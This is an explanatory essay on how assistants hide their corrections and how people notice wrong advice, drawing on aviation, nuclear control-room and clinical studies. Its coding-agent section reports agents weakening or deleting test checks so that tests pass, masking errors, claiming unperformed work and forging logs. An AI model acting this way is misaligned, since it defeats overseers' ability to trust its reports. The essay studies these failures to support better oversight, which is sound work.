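Programmers call this swallowing an error. In *AIRA*, Parris (2026) used a purpose-built scanner to look for swallowed errors and related patterns in 955 files attributed to AI and 955 written by people. The scanner reported 0.435 serious findings per file in the AI group and 0.242 in the human group, a ratio of 1.8. Parris suspects that training is responsible, because programs that crash tend to be rated worse than programs that return a plausible wrong answer, but the comparison doesn't test that explanation.

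The scanner also flags suspicious patterns, not confirmed bugs, and some may be deliberate and harmless. When Parris had a language model inspect the code instead, it reported about one problem for every 44 the scanner flagged. Parris takes this as a sign that language models overlook the same failures they produce. It could equally mean that the scanner raises many false alarms.

*Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) provides more direct evidence that the feedback loop matters. It compared a DeepSeek language model working alone with three coding agents built on DeepSeek. Each had to write tests that use stand-ins for other parts of a program, such as a database, and check that the program calls those parts correctly. The analysis covered 660 sets of tests that ran without crashing. The model working alone couldn't run its tests, and most of its failures came from stand-ins that behaved incorrectly.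 The agents could run and repair theirs, and most of their failures were in the checks (67% in Java and 82% in Python). Often the check was missing. According to the paper, agents frequently removed a crash by weakening or deleting a strict check. In one example, an agent replaced realistic data with a series of ones.

Those results come from a single run with one family of models, so the percentages may not hold for other agents. The pattern is still what one would expect from a loop that rewards tests for running.

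Ordinary testing often misses swallowed errors, because the relevant lines run only when something goes wrong. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined code changes that agents had submitted to software projects. Tests did not run 81% of the new Python lines inside error-handling blocks, or 86% of the Java ones, though the Java figure comes from only 43 lines. By comparison, tests missed 16% of ordinary assignments in Java. These figures don't show whether human programmers do any better. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that passing tests, even combined with a language model's review, was not enough to reveal silent security problems in agents' repairs.

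Silent failures can mislead the agent as well. In a case from *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), an agent ran a command to find and replace text in a file. The search text didn't match anything, so the file didn't change, but the command still returned a success code. The agent wrongly concluded that its original idea had failed and switched to a worse repair.

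*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) examines 547 incidents that users of coding tools reported publicly. In 13 of them, the agent masked an error or failing test without fixing the cause. One agent responded to a data-type error by disabling the code that checked the data. False reports were far more common. In 86 incidents, an agent said without evidence that it had done or investigated something, and in 53 it forged evidence, such as a log. An incident can count in several categories. These counts can't be used to calculate a failure rate because they include only what users noticed and reported, and users are unlikely to notice a well-hidden error.

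Coding agents already produce the kind of running commentary that Norman wanted from an autopilot, and they can comment on problems that no designer foresaw. The incidents show that commentary alone is not enough. A first officer's remark about correcting more and more is useful because it is based on the force needed on the wheel. Similarly, when an agent says all tests pass, it should include the test program's output. Al Hasan and Biswas recommend requiring such evidence for any action an agent says it has taken.

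### Ways to expose a hidden correction

The simplest remedy is to display the corrective effort next to the result, for instance the valve opening beside the tank level. But people can overlook the display, as trained crews did on both flights when the control wheel showed the effort. The hospital score seems a better model because it includes the effort in a number that staff already act on. Similarly, a coding tool could start its summary with a list of every test the agent changed and every error the new code catches.

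An alarm doesn't depend on someone looking at the right moment. Bainbridge recommended in 1983 that automatic systems should also watch for unusual movement in the variables they control. The alarm at 60% valve opening works well in the tank example, but only because the pump never changes speed. If the pump drew 7 L/s, the valve would stand at 70% without any leak, and the alarm would be false. A more reliable method is to compare the flows:

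leak = inflow − pumped outflow − rate at which the tank is filling

If the flow meters can detect a difference of 0.5 L/s, this catches the leak at minute 5, whatever the pump is doing. But it catches only leaks, and Norman's reservation was that an engineer has to think of each fault in advance.

A designer can also cap the assistant's authority, meaning how much correction it may apply. If the controller can open the valve only to 70%, the level starts to fall at minute 20 and the low-level alarm sounds at minute 30. The leak is 3 L/s by then, and the operator still has 3 L/s of inlet flow in reserve. But the controller can't keep up if the pump has to run faster than 7 L/s.

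Flight 006 shows that a cap isn't enough by itself, and that reaching it needs to set off an alarm. The autopilot could turn the wheel only 22.9°, while the recorder later showed the wheel turned as far as 59°, so the pilots had plenty of control in reserve. But the wheel's position was the only sign in the cockpit that the autopilot was nearing its limit, and once it reached that limit the aircraft began to roll.

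It is better still to alert the person before the limit. The time available is

time to limit = unused correction ÷ rate at which the correction is growing

At minute 10, the valve has 40 percentage points left and is using one per minute, so it will reach its limit at minute 50. If an operator needs 20 minutes to find and isolate the leak, the alert has to come by minute 30. On flight 006, an alert at 15° of wheel would have sounded at around 10:13, about 40 seconds before the autopilot reached its limit and almost two minutes before the captain disconnected it. That would probably have been enough time for a pilot to apply rudder, but not to work out an unfamiliar problem.

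The handover can be dangerous, because it may remove the correction. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the wheel returned to the centre within about four seconds, just when the aircraft most needed it to the left. A tank controller should leave the valve where it is when it hands over. The crew with the fuel leak made use of the same effect when they disconnected the autopilot to see what the aircraft would do. This is an easy way to find a hidden correction, as long as the correction is still small.

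For software, the equivalent remedy is to make code fail loudly. The exchange-rate function should report the error and stop the order. A team can set up its checking tools to reject code that catches every possible error and returns a default value. It can also require a person's approval before an agent changes an existing test. A test that switches off the exchange-rate service and checks that the order fails is also useful, because it runs the lines that normal tests miss. These measures are inferred from how the failures arise, and there is little evidence that they work. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* leaves to future research whether targeted checks reduce silent failures in real use.

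### When compensation is the assistant's job

People install these assistants because they compensate. An autopilot that didn't correct for gusts would be useless, and a crew would soon ignore one that reported every correction, so too many alarms can be as harmful as too few. Norman accepted this objection. He compared the attempts of the time at such reporting to a nagging "back-seat driver" and admitted that nobody yet knew how to do it well.

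One partial solution is for the assistant to report lasting corrections and ignore brief ones. Gusts push an aircraft both ways, so the corrections for them largely cancel out over time, whereas a dead engine always pulls it to the same side. Suppose ripples in the tank make the valve opening vary randomly around 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the controller records it every six seconds. An alarm set at 60% would sound falsely about 14 times an hour, because about 2.3% of readings would exceed that level by chance. Averaging the last 100 readings, which cover ten minutes, reduces the standard deviation to 5 ÷ √100, or 0.5 points. An alarm set to sound when this average is 3 points above normal would almost never be false, and it would catch the leak just before minute 8.

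Successive readings of real ripples are not fully independent, so the improvement would be smaller in practice. The averaging period also has to suit the fault. Ten minutes is fine for a slow leak, but on flight 006 less than four minutes passed between the first engine trouble and the loss of control.

The same distinction works for software. If a download fails once and succeeds on the second attempt, the fault is over and doesn't need to be reported. If every download now takes four attempts, the retries are hiding a fault that is still there, so the program should count them and report the increase. A program also doesn't have to stop for every error. An online shop can keep selling without product recommendations when that service fails. But it shouldn't make up a missing exchange rate, because customers and staff can't tell the invented figure from a real one.

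A correction that stays constant may need only a line in a daily report. If the leak stopped growing at 2 L/s, the controller could hold the level indefinitely and there would be no emergency. But the inlet could then keep up with a pumping rate of only 8 L/s instead of 10, and the operator should know that before someone speeds up the pump.

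## What should an assistant show while it is working?

Besides how hard an assistant is correcting for a fault, an operator may need to know whether it is halfway through a plan, relying on a bad reading, or waiting for someone to answer a question. Laitio, Savioja and Lappalainen (2013), in *Exploring Automation Awareness in Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms*, called this knowledge automation awareness and treated it as part of situation awareness. In their view, the sign of success is that operators can act on the automation when a situation calls for it.

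Human factors researchers use "transparency" to mean making an assistant's goals, activity, limits and effects visible to its user, but other engineers use it to mean nearly the opposite.

### Seeing into and seeing through

Designers can use the word "transparent" for two opposite kinds of system. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) call these "seeing-through" and "seeing-into" transparency in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*. Seeing-through transparency means the equipment is so responsive that users hardly notice it, so that someone steering a robot from a distance seems to be handling the object directly. Seeing-into transparency lets users look inside the automation to find out what it is doing and why.

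Seeing-through design can work very well. Electronic stability control, for example, saves thousands of lives a year by silently correcting a car when its tyres lose grip during braking or steering. The driver doesn't need to read about the correction and has no time to do so in a skid.

MCAS, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, shows how the same approach can fail. Boeing wanted the new aircraft to handle like earlier 737s, partly because retraining pilots is expensive. But its larger engines sat further forward and higher on the wing, which made it easier for a pilot to raise the nose too steeply after take-off and risk a stall. MCAS pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail. It acted during manual flight whenever a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Nothing in the cockpit showed that it was acting. Boeing also left it out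 of the flight crew manual and the training for pilots moving to the new model.

In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensors on two of these aircraft set off MCAS when it was not needed, and it pushed the nose down. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The pilots could feel something forcing the nose down and had a way to move the stabiliser themselves, but they did not understand what was causing the problem. By some accounts, Boeing told pilots about MCAS only after the first crash. The second crew may have known it existed, but they still had no display of what it was doing.

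Boeing considered a warning light for MCAS, then merged it with the light for an older system called speed trim. Even the separate light would have come on only when MCAS failed, not whenever it acted. Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep quiet about MCAS. According to the minutes of a company meeting, presenting it as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact".

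Skraaning and colleagues suspect that showing operators every function would overload them, and they speculate that a hidden MCAS might have been safe if it had compared several sensors. They don't say how a designer could tell in advance whether to show or hide a function. One reasonable test is to ask what the user would have to do if the hidden function went wrong. A driver can usually carry on driving if stability control stops working, but when MCAS went wrong, the pilots had to diagnose and counter it within minutes, so they needed to see it.

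### Three experiments with nuclear crews

The best evidence for showing more comes from *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019), which tested licensed crews in full-scope simulators of nuclear plants. The first two experiments studied the automation of individual components, including controllers, interlocks that block unsafe actions, and programs that switch a group of components on or off in a fixed order.

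The more transparent design showed automatic activity next to the component it affected and gave operators separate displays for checking controllers and programs in detail. The system also reported its activity in visual and spoken messages. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of 17 experiments, reports that crews using this design responded faster to both minor and major upsets, detected more deviations, completed more of their goals, and found the work less complex.

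In the first of the two experiments, the system reported which equipment had failed but not why, and the operators rated their situation awareness no higher than with a traditional display. In the second, the system also told some crews the cause, and their ratings rose. Including the cause, as in "Pump 2 has stopped because its oil pressure is low", suggests where to look. But the operators were rating their own awareness, and such ratings may partly measure confidence. The researchers also changed several parts of the display together, so nobody knows how much each part contributed.

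The third experiment was the 2009 start-up study mentioned earlier, in which a single agent carried out the operating procedures. Some of the time, the operators had to infer its actions from the plant's readings. At other times, they had two extra displays, which showed the current step, any alerts, the actions still to come and those already taken.

The extra displays were close to what most people would ask for from an AI agent. With them, the crews reported the same workload as without them and did no better on awareness or on reaching their goals. They also detected fewer deviations in the plant and made fewer checks.

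The review suggests that the operators struggled to watch the plant and the agent at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. Slides by Jamieson, reproduced by Johnsen (2011) in *Visualisering og grensesnitt*, describe what appears to be the same agent. When the agent met a problem, it paused and held the plant steady until an operator pressed "Continue". Operators liked the overview and said it helped them predict what would happen. The displays also increased their trust in the automation. But when the agent paused, they were unsure what to do, and they wanted more control over it.

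The third experiment doesn't establish that transparency works for simple automation but fails for agents, because it differed from the others in more than the type of automation. The information was on separate screens, and the operators had never worked with automation that ran a whole plant. Jamieson and Skraaning also list staffing, overview displays and scenario complexity among the things the researchers varied in the same study. Skraaning and Jamieson still advise caution about extending the transparency principle to agents. If the separate screens caused the trouble, a designer could fix it by moving the information to where operators already look. But a better layout won't be enough if people can't follow a process and an agent at once.

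The plant agent followed written procedures that the operators could know in advance. An AI coding agent decides its steps as it goes, so its user needs a display more but also has more to take in.

### A model with three levels

Designers who want a recipe often turn to the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, or SAT, which J. Y. C. Chen and colleagues published at the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. It sorts the information an agent could show into three levels:

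1. The agent's goals, intentions and proposed actions
2. The reasoning behind them
3. The outcomes it expects, and how uncertain they are

In one military study, the display for a robot that travelled with soldiers had three levels. The first showed the robot's current resources, the second showed its priorities, and the third showed how its choices would affect its resources later.

Eight of the 17 experiments in the review used this model. Skraaning and colleagues found that performance sometimes improved from level to level as predicted and sometimes didn't, and that the few results on situation awareness were weak. They considered it premature to call the model validated.

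Part of the problem is that researchers disagree about what belongs at each level. Skraaning and colleagues found inconsistencies even between displays from the laboratory that proposed the model. Another problem is that all 17 studies in the review added information cumulatively, so a display at the third level also contained everything from the first two. If people did better with it, the improvement could come from the forecasts alone or from some combination of forecasts and reasons. A designer with limited screen space can't tell which item to keep.

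The review's findings on transparency in general are more favourable. Results were promising when people responded to an agent's proposals and when they supervised an agent and could step in, but the benefits were unclear for people who only watched. Twelve of the 17 studies used participants who weren't experts in the task, and the smallest had only ten people.

Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. This doesn't show that transparency has no effect, since an average across different tasks and displays could easily hide a benefit that appears in only some of them. Still, a designer can't assume that a display will help just because it reveals more.

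### When the assistant makes a recommendation

A research group at the University of Western Australia that includes the psychologist Shayne Loft has studied one task in unusual detail. Participants choose which of two uncrewed vehicles should carry out a mission. They compare the vehicles on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover them. They weight each factor as the mission requires and allow for conditions on the route, such as traffic. An automated aid recommends a vehicle but is sometimes wrong.

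The more transparent displays include a graph of the aid's calculation. Suppose a vehicle needs 20 minutes to arrive and traffic will add another 10. If the aid has overlooked the traffic, the graph shows 20 minutes and no traffic symbol, although the map shows traffic on the route. A participant can find the mistake by comparing the graph with the map.

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students each completed 200 missions, half with the graph and half with a simpler display. The aid was right 75% of the time. With the graph, students decided faster, found the work easier and accepted correct advice more often. But they were no better at rejecting wrong advice, and they were more inclined to agree with the aid.

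An invented calculation shows how overall accuracy can rise this way. In 200 missions, the aid gives 150 correct recommendations and 50 wrong ones. Suppose people accept 80% of the correct ones and reject 70% of the wrong ones:

0.80 × 150 + 0.70 × 50 = 155 correct decisions

If a new display raises the first figure to 88% and leaves the second unchanged, the total rises to 167. People still make 15 mistakes by following the aid, as many as before. Those mistakes matter most to someone whose job is to take over when the assistant is wrong.

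An earlier experiment, *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, was more encouraging. Participants learned before each block of missions how reliable the aid would be. More transparency helped them reject wrong advice when they knew the aid was less reliable, but not when they knew it was highly reliable. Perhaps people check an aid's reasoning only when they have cause to doubt its advice.

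#### Showing confidence

If people check more when they have doubts, an assistant could tell them when to doubt it. The 2024 experiment also tested this by showing about half the students whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation, which they had learned meant 90% and 60%. The labels made no overall difference. When confidence was low, students rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the correct advice, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

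This is partly because even the recommendations marked "somewhat confident" were right 60% of the time. The two labels were equally common, so accepting every recommendation gave the right answer 75% of the time. Rejecting everything marked "somewhat confident" would have lowered that to (90 + 40) ÷ 2, or 65%. The label could help only by prompting people to check the advice better.

McGuirl and Sarter found in 2006 that pilots were less likely to follow bad advice about ice on the aircraft when they could see how confident the aid was. The aid was right on 89% of trials when its confidence was high but on only 25% when it was low. If there are two options and both confidence levels are equally common, doing the opposite of the low-confidence advice raises accuracy from 57% to 82%. So a confidence label is most useful when a low value means that the advice is probably wrong. If the advice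 is still right 60% of the time at the lowest confidence, the label does little to help people decide when to reject it.

#### Information without a recommendation

An assistant may work better if it shows its analysis and leaves the person to decide. People might then study the information more carefully, because they can't simply agree. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with 142 students. One group had only the basic display, another also saw the aid's final scores, and a third saw how the aid had calculated them. Every student completed 60 missions with recommendations, which were right 82.5% of the time, and 60 without.

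| Result | Without recommendations | With recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices, all groups | 85% | 89% |
| Correct choices, groups with extra information | 86% | 91% |
| Benefit of extra information over the basic display | Not significant | Significant |
| Correct judgments of whether the extra information was accurate | 94% | 93% |

The information significantly improved students' choices only when they also had a recommendation, even though they examined it slightly more carefully without one. This is probably because the students could already do the task well by hand, so the extra scores mainly helped them check a recommendation.

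Gegoff and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of extra information differed between the two conditions, and found no significant difference. The experiment therefore supports showing reasons alongside a recommendation, but it doesn't establish that the reasons are useless without one.

It also shows that people can decide faster when a display gives more detail. Correct decisions took an average of 14.2 seconds with the basic display, 19.9 seconds with the final scores, and 15.7 seconds when students could also see how the aid had calculated them. The researchers attribute the drop from 19.9 to 15.7 seconds to simple graphical symbols. Students who saw only the scores may have had to reconstruct the calculation before they could judge them.

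#### Letting people choose, and telling them beforehand

In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) let participants decide how much to see. The first of their two experiments had 73 students and 150 missions. Across both experiments, participants chose the fuller display on 41% of missions, and more often when a mission seemed difficult. The stakes didn't affect their choice. Having the choice didn't improve accuracy. A permanently fuller display made decisions faster, but it didn't improve accuracy in these experiments either. When the researchers combined these results with their earlier work on the same task, they found that fuller displays did improve accuracy. Rajabiyazdi's more doubtful conclusion covers different studies, so both conclusions can be right.

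An assistant can also be explained before the work starts. Before a simplified ship-collision task, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025, *Transparent systems, opaque results*) told participants which features of the situation the aid took into account. Participants then followed its advice more often and performed better. This kind of explanation takes up no space on the screen, but as with the vehicle displays, people can follow a mostly correct aid more often without getting better at catching its mistakes.

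Experienced people may respond differently from students. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested 34 ship navigators with a system for avoiding collisions and groundings. More transparency improved the navigators' awareness without adding to their workload, but they took longer to understand the situation when the system also displayed its reasoning. In a takeover, that delay leaves less time to act, so a ship's display might show the planned course immediately and the reasons only when the navigator clicks for them.

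### What a coding agent could show

None of these experiments used a coding agent. Anthropic's figures on how often users interrupt Claude Code don't show what those users saw on the screen just before they interrupted. For now, designers have to reason from evidence in other fields.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to speed up a shop's product page. Halfway through, the agent's display might read:

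```
Goal         Load the product page in under 1 second
Plan         Step 3 of 5: store prices instead of looking them up
Assumption   Prices change at most once a day (not checked)
Last command Run all tests
Changed      product_page.py, price_lookup.py, shared_settings.py
Tests        212 passed, 0 failed, 1 switched off by the agent
```

The shop changes its prices every hour, so customers would soon see old ones. Anyone who knows the shop can see that the assumption is false, but a programmer who looked only at the number of failures would find nothing wrong, because all the tests that ran have passed. After reading the last two lines, someone might also ask why a faster product page needs a change to settings that other programs share, and what the missing test would have checked.

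These lines don't all deserve the same trust. The software that runs the agent can record commands, changed files and test results without relying on the agent's account. The plan and the assumptions come from the agent, which may describe its work wrongly, as agents did in many of the incidents that Al Hasan and Biswas collected.

The same caution applies to an agent's reasoning. In the vehicle experiments, researchers built the graph to show the calculation behind the recommendation, including any mistakes, so a missing traffic symbol was a reliable clue. When a language model explains its code, it generates more text, which may leave out what actually led to the code. The laboratory results support showing an accurate account of the reasoning, but not the claim that a fluent explanation will help when nobody knows whether it is accurate.

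An agent's explanation can still be useful as something to check. If the plan includes two files but the recorded list contains three, the programmer has a reason to stop the agent and look. A tool could make that comparison automatically and highlight the third file. The agent could also point to the line of code or the document that supports each assumption, and mark any assumptions that have no support.

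Where the information appears probably matters too. The nuclear crews did well when automatic activity was shown beside the affected component, and badly when an agent's activity was shown on separate screens. For a programmer, the nearest equivalent of the first design is marking each change in the code itself, next to the result of any test that covers it. A separate dashboard with a scrolling commentary seems more like the second. An agent that pauses should also show why it stopped and what it will do when told to continue, because the plant operators were unsure about this.

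### Which items have evidence behind them

The table matches each item with the closest evidence from other settings.

| Item on a coding agent's display | Closest evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Commands, changed files and test results, shown beside the code | First two experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson | Faster responses and better detection by trained crews, though from a whole package of display changes |
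| The cause of a failed step | Second experiment by Skraaning and Jamieson | Higher self-rated awareness |
| Reasons for a suggested repair | Gegoff and colleagues and related experiments | Better decisions overall, mostly without better detection of wrong advice |
| Confidence in a suggestion | *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | No overall benefit when low confidence still meant "probably right" |
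| Plan and history on a separate screen | Third experiment by Skraaning and Jamieson | No benefit, and fewer deviations detected |
| Assumptions | No separate test in these experiments | Only the argument that users may know facts the agent lacks |

If there is room for only three lines, a designer could reasonably show the changed files, any tests that failed or didn't run, and the assumptions the agent hasn't checked. The first two most closely match what helped the nuclear crews, and software can record them without relying on the agent's account. The case for the third is weaker, but code based on a false assumption can pass every test, and the programmer may be the only one who knows the assumption is false.

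## How do people notice that the assistant's advice is wrong?

Wrong advice is harder to notice than an assistant that has stopped working, because it looks like good advice. To catch it, a person needs a reason to doubt it and then a way to check it.

Checking an assistant's advice can be as hard as doing the task without it. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) argues that checking a suggested diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one unaided. So the doctors who most need the advice may be the least able to check it. Checking is easier with some software for bowel examinations, which marks a suspicious spot on the video so that the doctor only has to look there. According to another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to an AI's output the harder it is to verify.

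### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an assistant's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It can also lead people to overlook problems that the assistant fails to flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes both kinds of error in aviation and monitoring tasks.

Sánchez describes an example of people acting on incorrect advice. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

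In another experiment, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When they worked alone, they found a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI missed, but only 39% when they used the AI. They may have taken the lack of a prompt as a sign that there was nothing to find.

Wrong advice from a colleague can mislead people just as easily as wrong advice from an AI. When researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI or to a human expert, the physicians' accuracy fell about equally in both cases.

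### Trials of wrong advice

In the 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors trained in the use of AI could resist wrong advice from a language model. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. About 70% of participants chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

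Physicians who received erroneous advice in three of six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received only sound advice. The difference was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnoses were correct in 76.1% and 90.5% of cases, respectively. These scores appear to average all six cases, including the three in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors did not lower scores in those three, the loss on the other three was about 28 points.

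The trial had no comparison group without access to AI, so some of the gap may come from help that the second group missed rather than from harm done by the errors. All the participants had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the training reduced that harm.

A larger study included the missing comparison with unaided clinicians. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 259 US clinicians written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these or none, and each condition has its own treatment. An AI model predicted how likely each condition was. On a set of predictions that were nearly all wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time unaided but only 50% when they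 saw the prediction.

Both experiments contained far more errors than a hospital would accept from a working system, so they measure how people respond to a wrong answer, not how often patients come to harm. A randomised trial of lung pathology software, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), gives a better idea of how often assistance improves or worsens diagnoses. Pathologists corrected a wrong diagnosis in 477 of 5,264 assisted readings and became less accurate in 32. The second number may be low because the software was seldom wrong, so it doesn't show that pathologists were good at catching errors.

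### Whether explanations help

An assistant can explain its advice to help people notice errors, and an influential 2023 *JAMA* study led by Jabbour tested this approach. *Artificial Intelligence in Relation to Accurate Information and Tasks in Gynecologic Oncology* reports that the study involved 457 clinicians and six written cases, and that some of the clinicians saw explanations with the AI's advice. Systematically biased advice made the clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect, according to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026).

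Most later work is consistent with that result. In one experiment, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and only to 88.5% when the AI also highlighted the parts of the image behind its answer. The second increase wasn't statistically significant, according to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes that almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

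*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for explanations. In the study, 101 US radiologists were given 20 cases with scans. Some worked alone, and the rest received a diagnosis from GPT-4 in one of three formats: with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five possibilities, or with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the radiologists who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received little or no explanation.

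Spitzer and colleagues interpret this as evidence that reasoning helps physicians find the model's mistakes, but their own figures make that doubtful. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the bare diagnosis. The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases against 75%), and the format's advantage disappeared in an analysis of only the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong. That analysis left out many of the cases where advice could matter most, so it doesn't settle the question. The ranked list clearly did harm, since radiologists who received it followed a wrong first suggestion with a wrong explanation 80% of the time.

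Whether people notice wrong advice also depends on what they already know. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians with an AI that diagnosed skin conditions. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's account of the version published in August 2026, explanations written by a language model raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when a convincing explanation accompanied bad advice. Experienced doctors can check an explanation against medical knowledge that a lay person may not have.

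### Answering before seeing the advice

The physicians in Xu's study deferred to the AI more when its answer came first, especially if it came with a written explanation. This supports a "commit-first" design, in which the clinician has to record a judgement before seeing the assistant's.

A direct comparison of the two orders found no such advantage. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 US physicians worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. They averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they did, compared with 75% for physicians using only conventional resources. The difference between the two orders wasn't significant, though the trial was designed to detect only gaps of ten points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI's answer first did significantly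 better, by 8.9 points.

Both studies can be right, because Xu's measured deference while Everett and colleagues measured accuracy. The AI in the Everett study scored close to 90% on its own and had no errors planted in its advice, and people who defer to an AI that accurate are usually right. A commit-first design is more useful when the assistant is often wrong, or when its rare errors are dangerous.

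Having the physician go first also takes longer. Cases took an average of 688 seconds when the physician went first and 631 when the AI did. That difference could be due to chance, but when the researchers excluded participants who hadn't followed the instructions, it grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. An extra minute and a half is reasonable for a difficult diagnosis, but too long for each of the hundred prescriptions a pharmacist might check in a day.

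The trial also found that the AI often repeated the physician's diagnoses when the physician went first and the AI received their answer along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the AI's output included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. This copying makes the AI much less useful as a second opinion. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes a pathology experiment in which AI advice that happened to match a pathologist's own mistaken estimate reinforced the mistake, an effect known as false confirmation. Designers should therefore have the assistant finish its own analysis before it receives the clinician's. This prevents copying, but the two can still make the same mistake independently.

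### Showing the sources

Another remedy is to put the evidence beside the advice so that a doctor can check the advice against it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 dermatology physicians and CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The physicians first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer.

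Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. On questions where the physician was right and CORA was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when none of the sources seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did.

It was reasonable to trust answers with a supporting source, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians consulted found one, and on 65.8% of the others. But an accurate source can still mislead. For example, a guideline may recommend a cream for rosacea when the patient has a different condition. The sample is also small, and the supporting sources weren't assigned at random. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously.

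The same data show how much a remedy can cost in correct advice rejected:

| Situation | Decisions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right, CORA wrong | 48 | Physicians gave up the right answer in 17 |
| Physician wrong, CORA right | 171 | Physicians adopted the right answer in 110 |

Suppose a new warning made physicians resist every wrong answer, saving 17 decisions. If it also made them reject another 10% of the 171 useful corrections, they would lose about 17 decisions and accuracy would be no better. A hospital might still want the warning if the errors it prevented were more dangerous than the ones it caused. But a designer who counts only the errors caught can easily make the overall result worse, because physicians in this study already failed to benefit from 61 correct answers.

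### Showing confidence and abstaining

An assistant can show how confident it is, to warn people when its advice may be wrong. In the vehicle experiments described earlier, low-confidence labels led students to reject more correct advice along with the wrong advice. The respiratory-failure study also suggests, less directly, that showing confidence has limits. Its AI scored each condition from 0 to 100 on a coloured bar from "unlikely" to "likely", and clinicians still did worse with wrong predictions than with none. No group saw the predictions without scores, so the scores may have reduced the harm somewhat.

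An assistant can also abstain by withholding predictions that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with about half of their clinicians. The screen replaced each withheld prediction with a message that the model "defers to you", but still showed predictions for the patient's other conditions.

| Result on the selected predictions | Unaided | AI prediction shown | AI abstained |
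|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Abstaining solved the problem of unneeded treatment but not of missed treatment. Clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the condition was absent, or concentrated on the conditions for which they could see a score. They had all been required to tick a box confirming that they understood the message, but this didn't prevent the increase in missed treatment. Missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision support and by 2 among those who had. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, which may explain part of the difference.

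The respiratory study used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A real assistant would probably do worse, because it can't know exactly which of its predictions are wrong. It could instead withhold all its predictions for a doubtful case. This reduced the harm from inaccurate AI in an earlier wildlife-conservation experiment, but the respiratory study didn't test it.

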